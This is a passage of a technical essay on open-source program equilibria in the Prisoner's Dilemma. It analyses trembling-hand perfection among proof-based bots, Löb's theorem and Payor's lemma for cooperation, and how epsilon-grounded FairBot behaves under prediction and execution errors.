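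When the opponent intends to submit PrudentBot, a player who submits the new program by mistake loses almost nothing, because it also earns 2 against PrudentBot. A player who submits TitForTatBot by mistake loses 1. Myerson's condition therefore makes b much smaller than z, so PrudentBot is the best reply and mutual PrudentBot is proper. When the opponent intends to submit FairBot, the new program earns only 1 and TitForTatBot earns 2, so b is much larger than z and mutual FairBot is also proper. If all mistakes are equally likely, PrudentBot is the only best reply.

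This table lists the results for each set of programs, starting with the two-program and three-program games from the first section. Each row adds one program to the row above.

| Programs allowed | Mutual DefectBot | Mutual FairBot | Mutual PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot and FairBot | not perfect | proper | not available |
| adding CooperateBot | perfect, not proper | proper | not available |
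| adding PrudentBot | not perfect | not perfect | proper |
| adding TitForTatBot | not perfect | proper | perfect, not proper |
| adding the program that cooperates only with PrudentBot | not perfect | proper | proper |

Adding an unusual program doesn't always change which equilibria are perfect. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Among the first four programs, only CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. If we add TrollBot to those four, CooperateBot earns 2 against it and the others earn 1, so PrudentBot no longer dominates CooperateBot. But CooperateBot still can't be part of an equilibrium, and PrudentBot still dominates FairBot, DefectBot and TrollBot, so mutual PrudentBot remains the only perfect equilibrium. TitForTatBot does change the result because, unlike TrollBot, it treats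 FairBot and PrudentBot differently.

We can also apply Selten's test to the main library that Duclaux and colleagues use. Its eight programs include CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, but not PrudentBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot is the only program in the library that gets a payoff of 3 against CupodBot, so no other program dominates it, and mutual DupocBot is perfect.

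Mutual DefectBot is perfect in this library too. A strategy that weakly dominated DefectBot would have to earn 3 against CooperateBot, and the only other programs that do so are DBot and EBot. DBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, and EBot cooperates with TitForTatBot and gets 0. DefectBot would get 1 in each case. If we add the bounded PrudentBot, however, it does at least as well as DefectBot against all nine programs and better against EBot, whichever way the open problem about proof length is resolved. Mutual DefectBot is then no longer perfect, but mutual DupocBot still is.

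Duclaux and colleagues explain that they did not use a much larger library because adding strictly dominated programs leaves the equilibria unchanged. This is true of Nash equilibria but not, in general, of perfect equilibria, because a player can still submit a dominated program by mistake, and the best reply may depend on how often that happens.

Mutual DefectBot isn't proper in any finite list of programs that contains FairBot, for the same reason as in the three-program game. FairBot never earns less than 1, so DefectBot can earn more than FairBot only against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. Under Myerson's condition, players submit all of those programs by mistake, in total, much less often than they submit FairBot by mistake.

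### Every program allowed

Now suppose players may submit any program. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. So for any program p, there is a program that cooperates with the exact text of p and defects against everything else. Against this program, p earns at least R = 2, and 3 if p defects. Any other program earns at most P = 1. Therefore, no program weakly dominates any other.

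It follows that every pure program equilibrium is perfect. ("Pure" means that each author settles on one program, though the program itself may randomise.) Let (p, q) be such an equilibrium. Suppose that the author of q makes mistakes as follows, where the last row gives every remaining program a positive probability:

| Program that arrives | Probability | Payoff of p minus the payoff of any rival |
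|---|---|---|
| q, as intended | 1 − δ − δ² | at least 0 |
| the program that cooperates only with p | δ | at least R − P = 1 |
| anything else | δ² in total | at least −(T − S) = −3 |

The first row follows from the definition of an equilibrium, since no rival does better than p against q. Adding the rows shows that p earns more than any rival by at least δ(R − P) − δ²(T − S), which is δ − 3δ². This is positive when δ is below 1/3, so p is the only best reply. We can give the author of p the same kind of mistakes, mostly towards a program that cooperates only with q, which makes q the only best reply too. As δ goes to zero, the mistakes vanish, and (p, q) meets Selten's definition.

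Mutual defection is one of the equilibria that survive. Suppose both players intend to submit DefectBot, and their most common mistake, made with probability δ, is to submit a program that cooperates only with DefectBot. DefectBot then earns at least 1 + 2δ, because it gets 3 against that program and at least 1 against any other. Any program other than DefectBot earns at most 1 + 2δ². If δ is 1%, DefectBot earns at least 1.02 and any other program earns at most 1.0002.

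Selten's test therefore rules out none of the many equilibrium payoff pairs in Tennenholtz's theorem, not even the lopsided one in which one player gets 1 and the other gets 2.5.

Selten's original definition is for finite games, and *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016) extends the idea to infinite ones with approximate equilibria. The argument above works without approximation because p is an exact best reply at every step.

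A limit on program length would weaken the result. A program that cooperates only with p has to identify p, usually by containing its text, so it will usually be longer than p. If p is close to the limit, such a program may exceed it. The argument still works for shorter programs.

One could also allow only what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, which act on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour and ignore how the code is written. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't. Barasz and colleagues report that if two modal agents ever behave differently towards a modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Against that agent, the first earns at least 2 and the second at most 1, so the second can't weakly dominate the first. The roles can also be reversed, so neither agent weakly dominates the other. PrudentBot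 therefore doesn't dominate FairBot even among modal agents. This doesn't prove that every equilibrium between modal agents is perfect, because a mixture of several programs might dominate a program that no single program dominates.

The weak point of all these arguments is the mistakes they assume. Few players who intended to submit DefectBot would accidentally submit a program that cooperates only with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues similarly do not expect anyone to encounter TrollBot or JustBot naturally. But Selten's definition doesn't require mistakes to be natural, and he did not say which mistakes are.

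Myerson's condition can't remedy this when there are infinitely many programs. FairBot has infinitely many rewritten versions, for example with extra spaces or unused lines. Against an opponent who nearly always submits FairBot, each version earns about 2, while DefectBot earns about 1. DefectBot's probability must then be at most κ times the probability of each version. The versions' probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some must be arbitrarily close to zero. DefectBot's probability would therefore have to be zero, but Myerson requires it to be positive. His test can't apply to mutual FairBot unless we limit the programs or treat all the versions as one.

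### Surviving every pattern of mistakes

The other way to strengthen the test is to require p and q to remain best replies to each other whatever the mistakes are, as long as they are rare enough, rather than only for mistakes we choose. With every program allowed, only strict equilibria can pass.

To see why, suppose that (p, q) isn't strict. Then some other program r earns as much as p against q. Suppose the player who intends to submit q makes the same kind of mistakes as before, but now mostly by submitting a program that cooperates only with r. Then r earns at least δ − 3δ² more than p, so p is no longer a best reply.

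Mutual FairBot fails because many other programs earn the same payoff against FairBot as FairBot does. Let FairBot* be FairBot with an extra space that the programming language ignores. FairBot* also earns 2 against FairBot, so if the opponent's most common mistake is to submit a program that cooperates only with FairBot*, a player should submit FairBot*. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and PrudentBot also tie with FairBot, and a suitable mistake by the opponent can make any of them a better choice than FairBot.

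Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, study a similar requirement for games in which payoffs depend on how many members of a population choose each strategy. An equilibrium must remain valid when players are slightly wrong about those numbers, in any direction. For almost all payoffs, the equilibria that pass are the strict ones. Program games don't have typical payoffs, because programs that behave alike always produce ties, but the argument above reaches the same conclusion without that assumption.

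Okada's definition of strict perfection is slightly more lenient. It requires each perturbed game to have an equilibrium close to the original one, so players may deliberately play other programs with small probability to offset the mistakes. Mutual DefectBot still fails, because FairBot earns more than DefectBot when FairBot is by far the most common mistake, and no deliberate adjustment changes this. Any program worth using against DefectBot defects against it, so DefectBot gets only 1 from that program and FairBot gets at least 1.

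Mutual FairBot fails under Okada's definition too, though the proof is longer. Let player 2's most common mistake be the program that cooperates only with FairBot*, and let player 1's be FairBot* itself. To stop player 1 from switching to FairBot*, player 2 would have to deliberately use some program that defects against FairBot*. That program loses whenever player 1 submits FairBot* by accident. It can make up the loss only by exploiting another program that player 1 deliberately uses, which must then gain elsewhere. But two FairBots already earn 4 between them, the highest total in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The gains and losses from all the deliberate changes therefore add up to a net loss when the other mistakes are rare enough, so at least one player would do better to stop making them. With small changes, the argument also applies to PrudentBot, but it doesn't cover every equilibrium with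 ties.

Mutual CliqueBot passes both versions of the test. If the opponent makes mistakes with total probability δ, CliqueBot earns at least 2(1 − δ) + δ = 2 − δ, because it defects against every other program and so gets at least 1 from each mistake. Any other program earns at most 1 against CliqueBot and 3 against the mistakes, for a total of at most 1 + 2δ. CliqueBot is therefore the only best reply whenever δ is below 1/3. This limit cannot be raised, because if the opponent submits CliqueBot with probability 2/3 and a program that cooperates with everything except CliqueBot with probability 1/3, CliqueBot and DefectBot both earn 5/3.

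A similar calculation works for any strict equilibrium between programs that don't randomise. A player who switches to another program loses at least 1 when the opponent submits the intended program and gains at most 3 when the opponent doesn't, so the equilibrium survives if 1 − δ > 3δ, that is, if δ < 1/4.

Few program equilibria are strict. Mutual defection never is, because a player could switch to another program that still defects and earn at least as much. Suppose instead that two programs cooperate with each other and neither randomises. If player 2's program also cooperated with some other program, player 1 could switch to that program and earn at least 2, so the equilibrium wouldn't be strict. The strict equilibria are therefore pairs in which each program cooperates only with the other's exact text, such as two copies of CliqueBot.

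Oesterheld calls this same equilibrium fragile, but fragility and strict perfection are different properties. Suppose that each player has a 1% chance of submitting a version with one extra space. Two CliqueBots then fail to cooperate in about 2% of games, and each player gets 1 instead of 2 when that happens. Two FairBots always cooperate. Strict perfection depends only on whether such mistakes would make a player want to change programs, not on how much they reduce payoffs. A player who submits CliqueBot wouldn't want to change.

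The result of the strictest test also depends on which programs are allowed. Mutual FairBot passes when the only alternatives are CooperateBot and DefectBot, no equilibrium passes in the five-program game, and mutual CliqueBot passes when every program is allowed. Calling a program equilibrium trembling-hand perfect therefore means little unless we also know which programs the players could have submitted and which mistakes they were likely to make.

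## What happens to proof-based cooperation when no behaviour is certain?

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots can prove this about each other, although each proof seems to depend on the other, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. But if each program has a tiny, visible chance of doing the opposite of what it chose, two FairBots stop cooperating altogether, because neither can prove that the other will cooperate.

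### Löb's theorem

Let x be any statement of arithmetic. Löb's theorem shows that if a system of axioms proves "if x is provable, then x is true", it also proves x itself. This holds even though the conditional seems harmless, since we expect whatever the axioms prove to be true.

Suppose, for example, that x is 0 = 1. The conditional then amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means that arithmetic is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic proves this claim, it also proves 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

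The usual proof relies on a statement L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then x". Gödel's methods let us write such statements in arithmetic. The argument then has five steps:

1. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "L is provable" also has a proof.
2. L and "L is provable" together imply x, so x has a proof too.
3. We assumed that the axioms prove "if x is provable, then x". So if L is provable, x is true.
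4. The last sentence is L itself, so we have proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and x follows by step 3.

Arithmetic can carry out all these steps itself, so it proves x.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let x be the statement that FairBot 1 and FairBot 2 both cooperate. If x is provable, FairBot 1 finds a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, so it cooperates. Likewise, FairBot 2 finds a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, so it cooperates too. Therefore, if x is provable, x is true. This implication follows from the two programs' code and is provable in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem x is also provable in arithmetic. Both programs therefore find the proofs they search for and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft.

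The two programs don't need the same axioms to cooperate, as long as both can prove everything that some suitable shared system proves. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots cooperate even though one assumes that arithmetic is inconsistent and the other assumes that it is consistent.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and such a proof doesn't require the other program to have finished running. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots do. Everyone's first answer was wrong, including Critch's own. The tempting mistake is to think that each program must wait for the other to go first, so both searches fail.

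Critch analysed a bounded version of FairBot, which searches only proofs of up to about k characters, because the unbounded version may have to search through infinitely many proofs and so could not be run. If the search fails, FairBot defects, whereas CupodBot cooperates. Two copies of the bounded FairBot defect if k is tiny. To show that they cooperate once k is large enough, Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem for a statement x(k) that depends on k. Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that x(k) is true if it has a proof within a certain length. If that length grows fast enough with k, the axioms also prove x(k) for every k above some fixed number.

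Critch's result also covers two programs with different code and limits. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates, and search further when the opponent's code is longer. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified that bounded FairBot cooperates with itself, using Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

### A one per cent chance of error

Suppose every program must contain a visible line that flips its chosen action with probability ν. FairBot then can't prove that its opponent cooperates. Searching for longer won't help, because a sound proof system has no proof of a false claim, however long. FairBot therefore chooses to defect against every program, including CooperateBot and a copy of itself.

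Löb's theorem still holds, but one of the premises needed to apply it to two FairBots is missing. A proof that both cooperate would make both choose to cooperate, but either action might then flip, so the code no longer guarantees that they cooperate if it is provable that they do.

If ν is 0.01 and both programs chose to cooperate, each player would earn 2 − ν = 1.99. Because both choose to defect, each earns 1 + ν = 1.01. Making the error rarer doesn't help. At one error in a million, each player earns 1.000001. The payoff is 2 when ν is exactly zero and jumps down to about 1 at any small positive ν. (This calculation uses only FairBot's definition and the running payoffs, and is not a published result.)

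Random numbers in the opponent's code are not enough to cause this collapse. Without errors, FairBot and epsilon-grounded FairBot still cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's proof uses the fact that if FairBot cooperates, so does epsilon-grounded FairBot, whatever its random numbers are. By Löb's theorem, it follows that both cooperate.

PrudentBot needs a slight change, because epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε even against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and it cooperates with epsilon-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε.

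### Cooperating above a threshold

The same idea repairs FairBot. Threshold FairBot chooses to cooperate if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least θ, and otherwise chooses to defect.

Let x now be the statement that two threshold FairBots each cooperate with probability at least θ. If x is provable, both programs find the proof and choose to cooperate, so each actually cooperates with probability 1 − ν. If θ is at most 1 − ν, the code therefore again guarantees that x is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem x is provable. Both programs choose to cooperate, and each player earns 2 − ν. If θ is above 1 − ν, no program can cooperate often enough, and both programs choose to defect as before. With a 1% error rate, any threshold up to 99% restores cooperation. The two thresholds can also differ, provided neither is above 1 − ν.

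Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, had already used Löb's theorem in this way. Their program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. They showed that two copies both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or q² of the time if their random choices are independent. When q is 0.99, these rates are 98% and 98.01%. The difference doesn't affect expected payoffs in the running example, which depend only on how often each player cooperates. Unlike their program, Threshold FairBot can require a cooperation rate, θ, that is lower than its own, 1 − ν.

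This approach requires a way to prove statements about probability within arithmetic. Oesterheld treats a random program as an ordinary program that receives a string of random bits as an extra input. Suppose a program flips its action only when its first seven bits are all zero. There are 128 strings of seven bits, so the error rate is 1/128, or about 0.8%. To prove that the program cooperates with probability at least 120/128, it is enough to show that it cooperates for at least 120 of those strings.

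### The price of tolerance

Threshold FairBot treats an opponent that cooperates with probability exactly θ the same as one that cooperates more often. An opponent can take advantage of this by defecting on purpose.

Suppose player 1's program provably cooperates with probability c against player 2's threshold FairBot. If c is at least θ, threshold FairBot chooses to cooperate, and player 1 earns 1 − c + 2(1 − ν). This payoff falls as c rises, so the best choice in this range is c = θ, which earns 3 − 2ν − θ. If c is below θ, threshold FairBot chooses to defect and player 1 earns at most 1 + ν, which is less whenever θ is at most 1 − ν and ν is below 1/2. Player 1's best response is therefore to cooperate with probability exactly θ, provided θ is at least ν, since errors make every program cooperate at least that often.

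These are the resulting payoffs when the error rate is 1%:

| Threshold θ | Best-responding opponent earns | Threshold FairBot earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.95 | 2.03 | 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 2.08 | 1.81 |
| 0.50 | 2.48 | 1.01 |

Each percentage point of unnecessary tolerance raises the opponent's payoff by 0.01 and lowers threshold FairBot's by 0.02. At a threshold of 0.50, threshold FairBot gets no more than it would from mutual defection. Two threshold FairBots form an equilibrium only if the threshold θ is exactly 1 − ν, because at any lower threshold either player could gain by submitting a program that cooperates less.

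Even so, setting the threshold slightly too high is much worse than setting it slightly too low. Suppose player 2 doesn't know whether the error rate will be 1% or 2%. If player 2 sets θ at 0.99 and the rate is 2%, cooperation collapses and player 2 earns 1.02 instead of 1.98. If player 2 sets θ at 0.98 and the rate is 1%, a best-responding opponent reduces player 2's payoff from 1.99 to 1.97. The lower threshold is therefore better unless player 2 is at least about 98% sure that the rate will be 1%.

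If the rules state the error rate ν, a program can read it and set θ to 1 − ν. Two copies of this program each earn 2 − ν at every error rate below 1/2, so their payoffs no longer jump when ν reaches zero. If the rules also fix the wording and position of the error line, FairBot can drop the threshold and search for a proof that the opponent chooses to cooperate before any flip. The choice can be certain even though the resulting action isn't, and an opponent that adds random defections of its own fails the test. Neither method works if authors declare their own programs' error rates, because an author could then present deliberate defection as an error.

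Critch and colleagues' program removes the temptation in a different way, by cooperating only as often as it demands of its opponent. Two copies earn 1 + q each. An opponent that cooperates more than q of the time earns less, and one that cooperates less often fails the test. But this makes low values of q stable too. If both authors pick 0.95, each earns 1.95, and neither can gain by changing programs alone, even if the error rate would allow 1.99. (The payoff calculations in this subsection follow from the definitions and are not published results.)

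### From proofs to credences

Few real programs could prove exact probabilities about one another. A program is more likely to estimate the probability that its opponent will cooperate, and to cooperate if that estimate, called its credence, is high enough. One might try to adapt Löb's theorem to credences by replacing "x is provable" with "the system's credence in x is above 90%". The theorem would then be that if a system proves "if the credence in x is above 90%, then x is true", it also proves x.

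This version is false. Let x be 0 = 1 again. A sensible system gives 0 = 1 a credence near zero and can prove that it does. It can therefore prove that the "if" part of the conditional is false, which is enough to prove the whole conditional. If the credence version of Löb's theorem were true, the system would also prove 0 = 1. The original theorem avoids this problem because arithmetic can't prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

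Demski (2025) gives an everyday version of the point in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. Someone can think their belief about x is very probably accurate without thinking x is probable, for example because they consider x very unlikely.

The proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at its first step, which assumes that if L has a proof, "L is provable" has one too. The equivalent step for credences would require a system whose credence in L is above 90% to be just as confident that this credence is above 90%. In known theories that avoid contradiction, a system can be sure of its own credences only to within a margin. This margin can be as small as we like but not zero, and any nonzero margin stops the argument.

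*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* explains how researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lost Löb-based cooperation when they moved from proofs to probabilistic predictions. One replacement it describes is NicerBot, which cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to. If their predictions are accurate, two NicerBots raise each other's probability of cooperating to 1. But NicerBot is not a best response to itself. With the running payoffs, if NicerBot adds ε to the predicted probability, an opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε earns 2 + ε, while one that always cooperates earns 2.

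The post's own proposal, ProbabilisticFairBot, copies a randomly sampled prediction of its opponent's action and cooperates if it receives no prediction. The predictions come from an idealised source that is always accurate about the probabilities. One reader objected that real programs would have to produce these predictions themselves, and would first need to prove that the opponent followed the same scheme. If they can use Löb's theorem to do that, they may as well use it to cooperate directly.

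### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a different route to cooperation, and *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) uses it to show that whole groups of programs can cooperate. If □x means "x is provable", Payor's lemma is that any system that proves □(□x → x) → x also proves x.

The formula is easier to understand if x means "everyone in the group cooperates". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023), □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. By the lemma, if a group will cooperate whenever it can verify its own trustworthiness, then it does cooperate.

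The proof has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not it is provable.
2. □x → □(□x → x). By line 1, a proof of x gives a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 has a proof, so it is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 5 and 3.

The proof doesn't need the self-referential statement L, or the step from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". Critch counts about 6 lines of logic to prove cooperation this way, and about 18 to prove it by first proving Löb's theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) instead counts the layers of one program reasoning about another that each argument needs, and finds two for Payor's lemma and four for Löb's theorem.

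That post also describes a "Payorian FairBot", which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate whenever its own cooperation is provable. *Is there only one FairBot* shows that this condition is logically equivalent to the original FairBot's. The Payorian version therefore cooperates with the same opponents and, like FairBot, stops cooperating with its copies if each has a visible 1% chance of error. Payor's lemma gives a simpler proof of cooperation, but it doesn't by itself make proof-based programs more tolerant of errors.

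### Payor's lemma with credences

The lemma may be more useful for credences. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) presents a version that Abram Demski had proposed earlier that year. In this version, □ₚx means "the credence in x is above p", where p is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the system proves □ₚ(□ₚx → x) → x, then it proves x.

The proof has the same six lines and needs two assumptions. The first, necessitation, is that if the system proves x, it also proves that its credence in x is above p. The second, weak distributivity, is that if the system proves that x implies y, it also proves that if its credence in x is above p, so is its credence in y.

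The second assumption is called weak because it applies only when the system has proved the implication. If a system is more than 90% confident in x, and more than 90% confident that x implies y, we can conclude only that its credence in y should be above 80%. Repeating such steps would keep lowering the threshold. Payor's proof avoids this because the only implication it needs at this point is line 1, which is true by logic alone.

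Kumar applies the lemma to three agents with different thresholds, such as 80%, 90% and 95%. Each agent assesses the conditional "if the credence that everyone will cooperate is above 95%, then everyone cooperates", and cooperates if its credence in that conditional is above its own threshold. A credence above the highest threshold is above all three, so in that case the lemma applies and everyone cooperates.

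The main doubt is whether any sensible system satisfies both assumptions. A system that assigns probability 1 to every statement does, but those statements include every contradiction. Kumar relies on a theory that Paul Christiano and others developed, in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If the probability it assigns to a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that it lies between them. Kumar then assumes that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable.

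Demski replied that this last assumption is false. Let M be the statement "the credence in M is below 1". If the credence in M were below 1, the system would assign credence 1 to that fact, which is M itself, and this is a contradiction. The credence in M must therefore be 1. But then M is false, and a sound system can't prove it. Kumar needs the assumption to derive both necessitation and weak distributivity, so the objection undermines the argument that Christiano's theory supports the lemma, but not the six-line proof. In a note added in October 2024, Kumar called the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asked readers not to take it literally, but stood by some of its core intuitions.

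Another reader asked what happens if each agent cooperates only with some probability when its condition is met, as it would with visible execution errors. If three agents each cooperate with probability above 2/3, the same reasoning still gives a positive credence that all three cooperate. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their error rates, so with an error rate of 1%, this credence can be about 97% for three agents and 98% for two. Unlike FairBot's cooperation, this result doesn't disappear as soon as ν is above zero. But Demski noted that the conclusion is weaker, because the system proves only that it has a high credence that the agents will cooperate, not that they will. We should therefore expect cooperation only if the system's credences are reliable.

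In the 2025 comparison, Demski argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile under uncertainty. An agent that is confident in both standard arithmetic and a slightly stronger system shouldn't care much which one it uses, but this small difference in axioms can decide whether cooperation succeeds. Demski considers Payor's lemma a more promising basis for reasoning with credences. However, Critch's rule works only in games where someone has already defined what counts as cooperation, and Demski has not yet found a way to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure for credences.

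## How much do simulating programs cooperate when their predictions can be wrong?

A proof-based program can only handle opponents whose code it can reason about. Cooper and colleagues point out that this may rule out opponents such as large neural networks. A program that runs its opponent's code doesn't need to reason about it.

The simplest such program runs the opponent and copies what it does. This works if only one player uses it. If player 2 knows that player 1 has submitted this program, player 2 earns 2 with a program that cooperates and 1 with a program that defects. But two such programs would simulate each other forever, so Duclaux and colleagues concentrate on proof-based programs.

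### How ε ends the regress

Epsilon-grounded FairBot avoids endless simulation by cooperating with probability ε and running its opponent otherwise. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements the program in five lines of Python.

When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each run has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain is certain to end. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so without errors two copies always cooperate.

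If each copy cooperates with probability x, then x = ε + (1 − ε)x. For any positive ε, the only solution is x = 1. If ε is zero, the equation reduces to x = x, so copying alone doesn't determine what the programs do.

The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 0.01 and 9 when ε is 0.1. This matters if programs have a time limit, as they did in a tournament that Filan entered. If the limit allows 100 nested simulations, about 36% of chains exceed it when ε is 0.01, but only about 1 in 42,000 do when ε is 0.1.

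To check that two copies form an equilibrium, suppose player 1 submits a program that cooperates with probability c against player 2's epsilon-grounded FairBot. Player 2's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so player 1 earns

1 − c + 2(ε + (1 − ε)c) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

If ε is below 1/2, player 1's expected payoff rises with c, so player 1 does best by always cooperating and earns 2. If ε is above 1/2, player 2's program cooperates outright so often that player 1 does better by defecting. Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The limit is higher because the other player's cooperation is worth 3 in that game and 2 in ours.

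Similar programs had appeared in online discussions since at least 2013. One version of NicerBot follows the same rule, but gets the opponent's probability of cooperating from an idealised source instead of running the opponent. The version in the previous section adds ε to that probability, so an opponent can profit by defecting with probability ε. Against epsilon-grounded FairBot, the same opponent earns 2 − ε + 2ε², which is less than 2 for any ε below 1/2.

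### From repeated games to programs

Epsilon-grounded FairBot plays a kind of tit for tat in which the simulations are the earlier rounds and the real game is the last. Cooperating outright corresponds to tit for tat's cooperative first move, and copying a simulated action to copying the opponent's previous move.

Oesterheld turns this analogy into a general method for writing programs for two-player games. We choose an opening action and a rule for responding to the opponent's last action. The program plays the opening action with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and applies the rule to the result. In a game with many degrees of cooperation, for example, the rule could be to cooperate slightly more than the opponent just did.

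The program inherits properties of the original strategy, including its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the strategy does. Suppose tit for tat plays a repeated game against someone who always defects, and the game ends with probability ε after each round. Tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. If we weight each round by its probability of being the last, tit for tat averages 1 − ε and the defector averages 1 + 2ε. Epsilon-grounded FairBot and DefectBot earn the same payoffs against each other in a single game.

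The recipe works only for strategies that depend solely on the opponent's last action. This excludes grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. It also excludes win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes a related scheme in which the programs don't randomise, but their authors randomise which program to submit. An author sometimes submits CooperateBot, sometimes TitForTatBot, sometimes a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with TitForTatBot, and so on. An opponent facing CooperateBot might have reason to defect, but it could be inside a simulation run by TitForTatBot.

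### When predictions go wrong

Now suppose that whenever epsilon-grounded FairBot simulates its opponent, it misreads the resulting action with probability η. Simulated copies make the same kind of mistake, independently. (The error calculations from here on use only the programs' definitions. No published paper seems to give them.) When two copies meet, each cooperates with probability

x = ε + (1 − ε)[(1 − η)x + η(1 − x)].

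The first term is for cooperating outright. The terms in brackets are for correctly reading a simulated cooperation and for mistaking a simulated defection for cooperation. Solving for x gives

x = (ε + η − εη) / (ε + 2η − 2εη).

Each player earns 1 + x. This table gives some examples:

| ε | η | Cooperation rate | Payoff to each player | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.668 | 1.668 | 99 |
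| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.924 | 1.924 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 1.990 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.524 | 1.524 | 99 |

When ε and η are both 1%, cooperation falls by a third, even though each prediction is 99% accurate, because a long chain of simulations has many chances for error. Every chain starts from a program that cooperates outright, and each misreading on the way up switches cooperation to defection or defection to cooperation. The real program therefore cooperates only if the number of misreadings is even, which happens about 57% of the time in a chain of exactly 99 simulations. The overall rate is higher because many chains are much shorter.

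When the opponent doesn't simulate anything, only one prediction can be wrong. With the same 1% rates, epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates 99% of the time with CooperateBot and 2% of the time with DefectBot. It cooperates considerably more often with CooperateBot than with its own copies.

Making both ε and η small doesn't guarantee cooperation, because x depends on their ratio. If η goes to zero while ε stays fixed, x approaches 1. If ε goes to zero while η stays fixed, the chains become so long that x approaches 1/2. If the two go to zero together and stay equal, x approaches 2/3. Other ratios can give any limit between 1/2 and 1.

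The cooperation rate therefore depends on how large ε is compared with η. When η is 1%, a cooperation rate of 90% requires ε to be at least 7.4%, and a rate of 99% requires about 49.5%, just under the highest ε that allows an equilibrium without errors. Defectors also earn more when ε is larger, since DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε when there are no errors. The next section examines whether players would still choose this program when predictions can fail.

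### Visible and invisible execution errors

When a program simulates its opponent, it also runs the line that causes a visible execution error. These flips, which occur with probability ν in each run, therefore accumulate along the chain just as misreadings do. Two copies each end up cooperating with probability

(ε + ν − 2εν) / (ε + 2ν − 2εν).

If ε and ν are both 0.01, this is 0.664. It is slightly lower than the 0.668 for misreadings because a flip can also turn the cooperation that starts the chain into defection.

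If the flips happen outside the programs, the simulations contain no errors and only the final action can go wrong. Each program then earns 1.99. When the flips are visible, each earns only 1.664, because a program that sees its opponent's errors copies them.

With the same visible error, two FairBots earn 1.01 each and two threshold FairBots earn 1.99 each, so the payoff for epsilon-grounded FairBot falls between theirs. Unlike FairBot, epsilon-grounded FairBot always cooperates more as errors become rarer if ε stays fixed.

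### Checking a prediction more than once

Repeating an unreliable prediction can reduce errors. If the simulation runs correctly but the program sometimes misreads the output, it can read the same output three times and go with the majority. This cuts a 1% error rate to about 0.03%. With ε at 0.01, cooperation between two copies then rises from 67% to 97%, without any extra simulations. Repetition doesn't help if a bug produces the same wrong answer every time.

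Programs could also avoid most of the simulations. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that a clever compiler could detect that two epsilon-grounded FairBots merely pass cooperation up a chain, and replace the process with an instruction to cooperate. This would remove errors from running the simulations. It wouldn't remove visible execution errors, because a correct analysis of the code would give the same 0.664.

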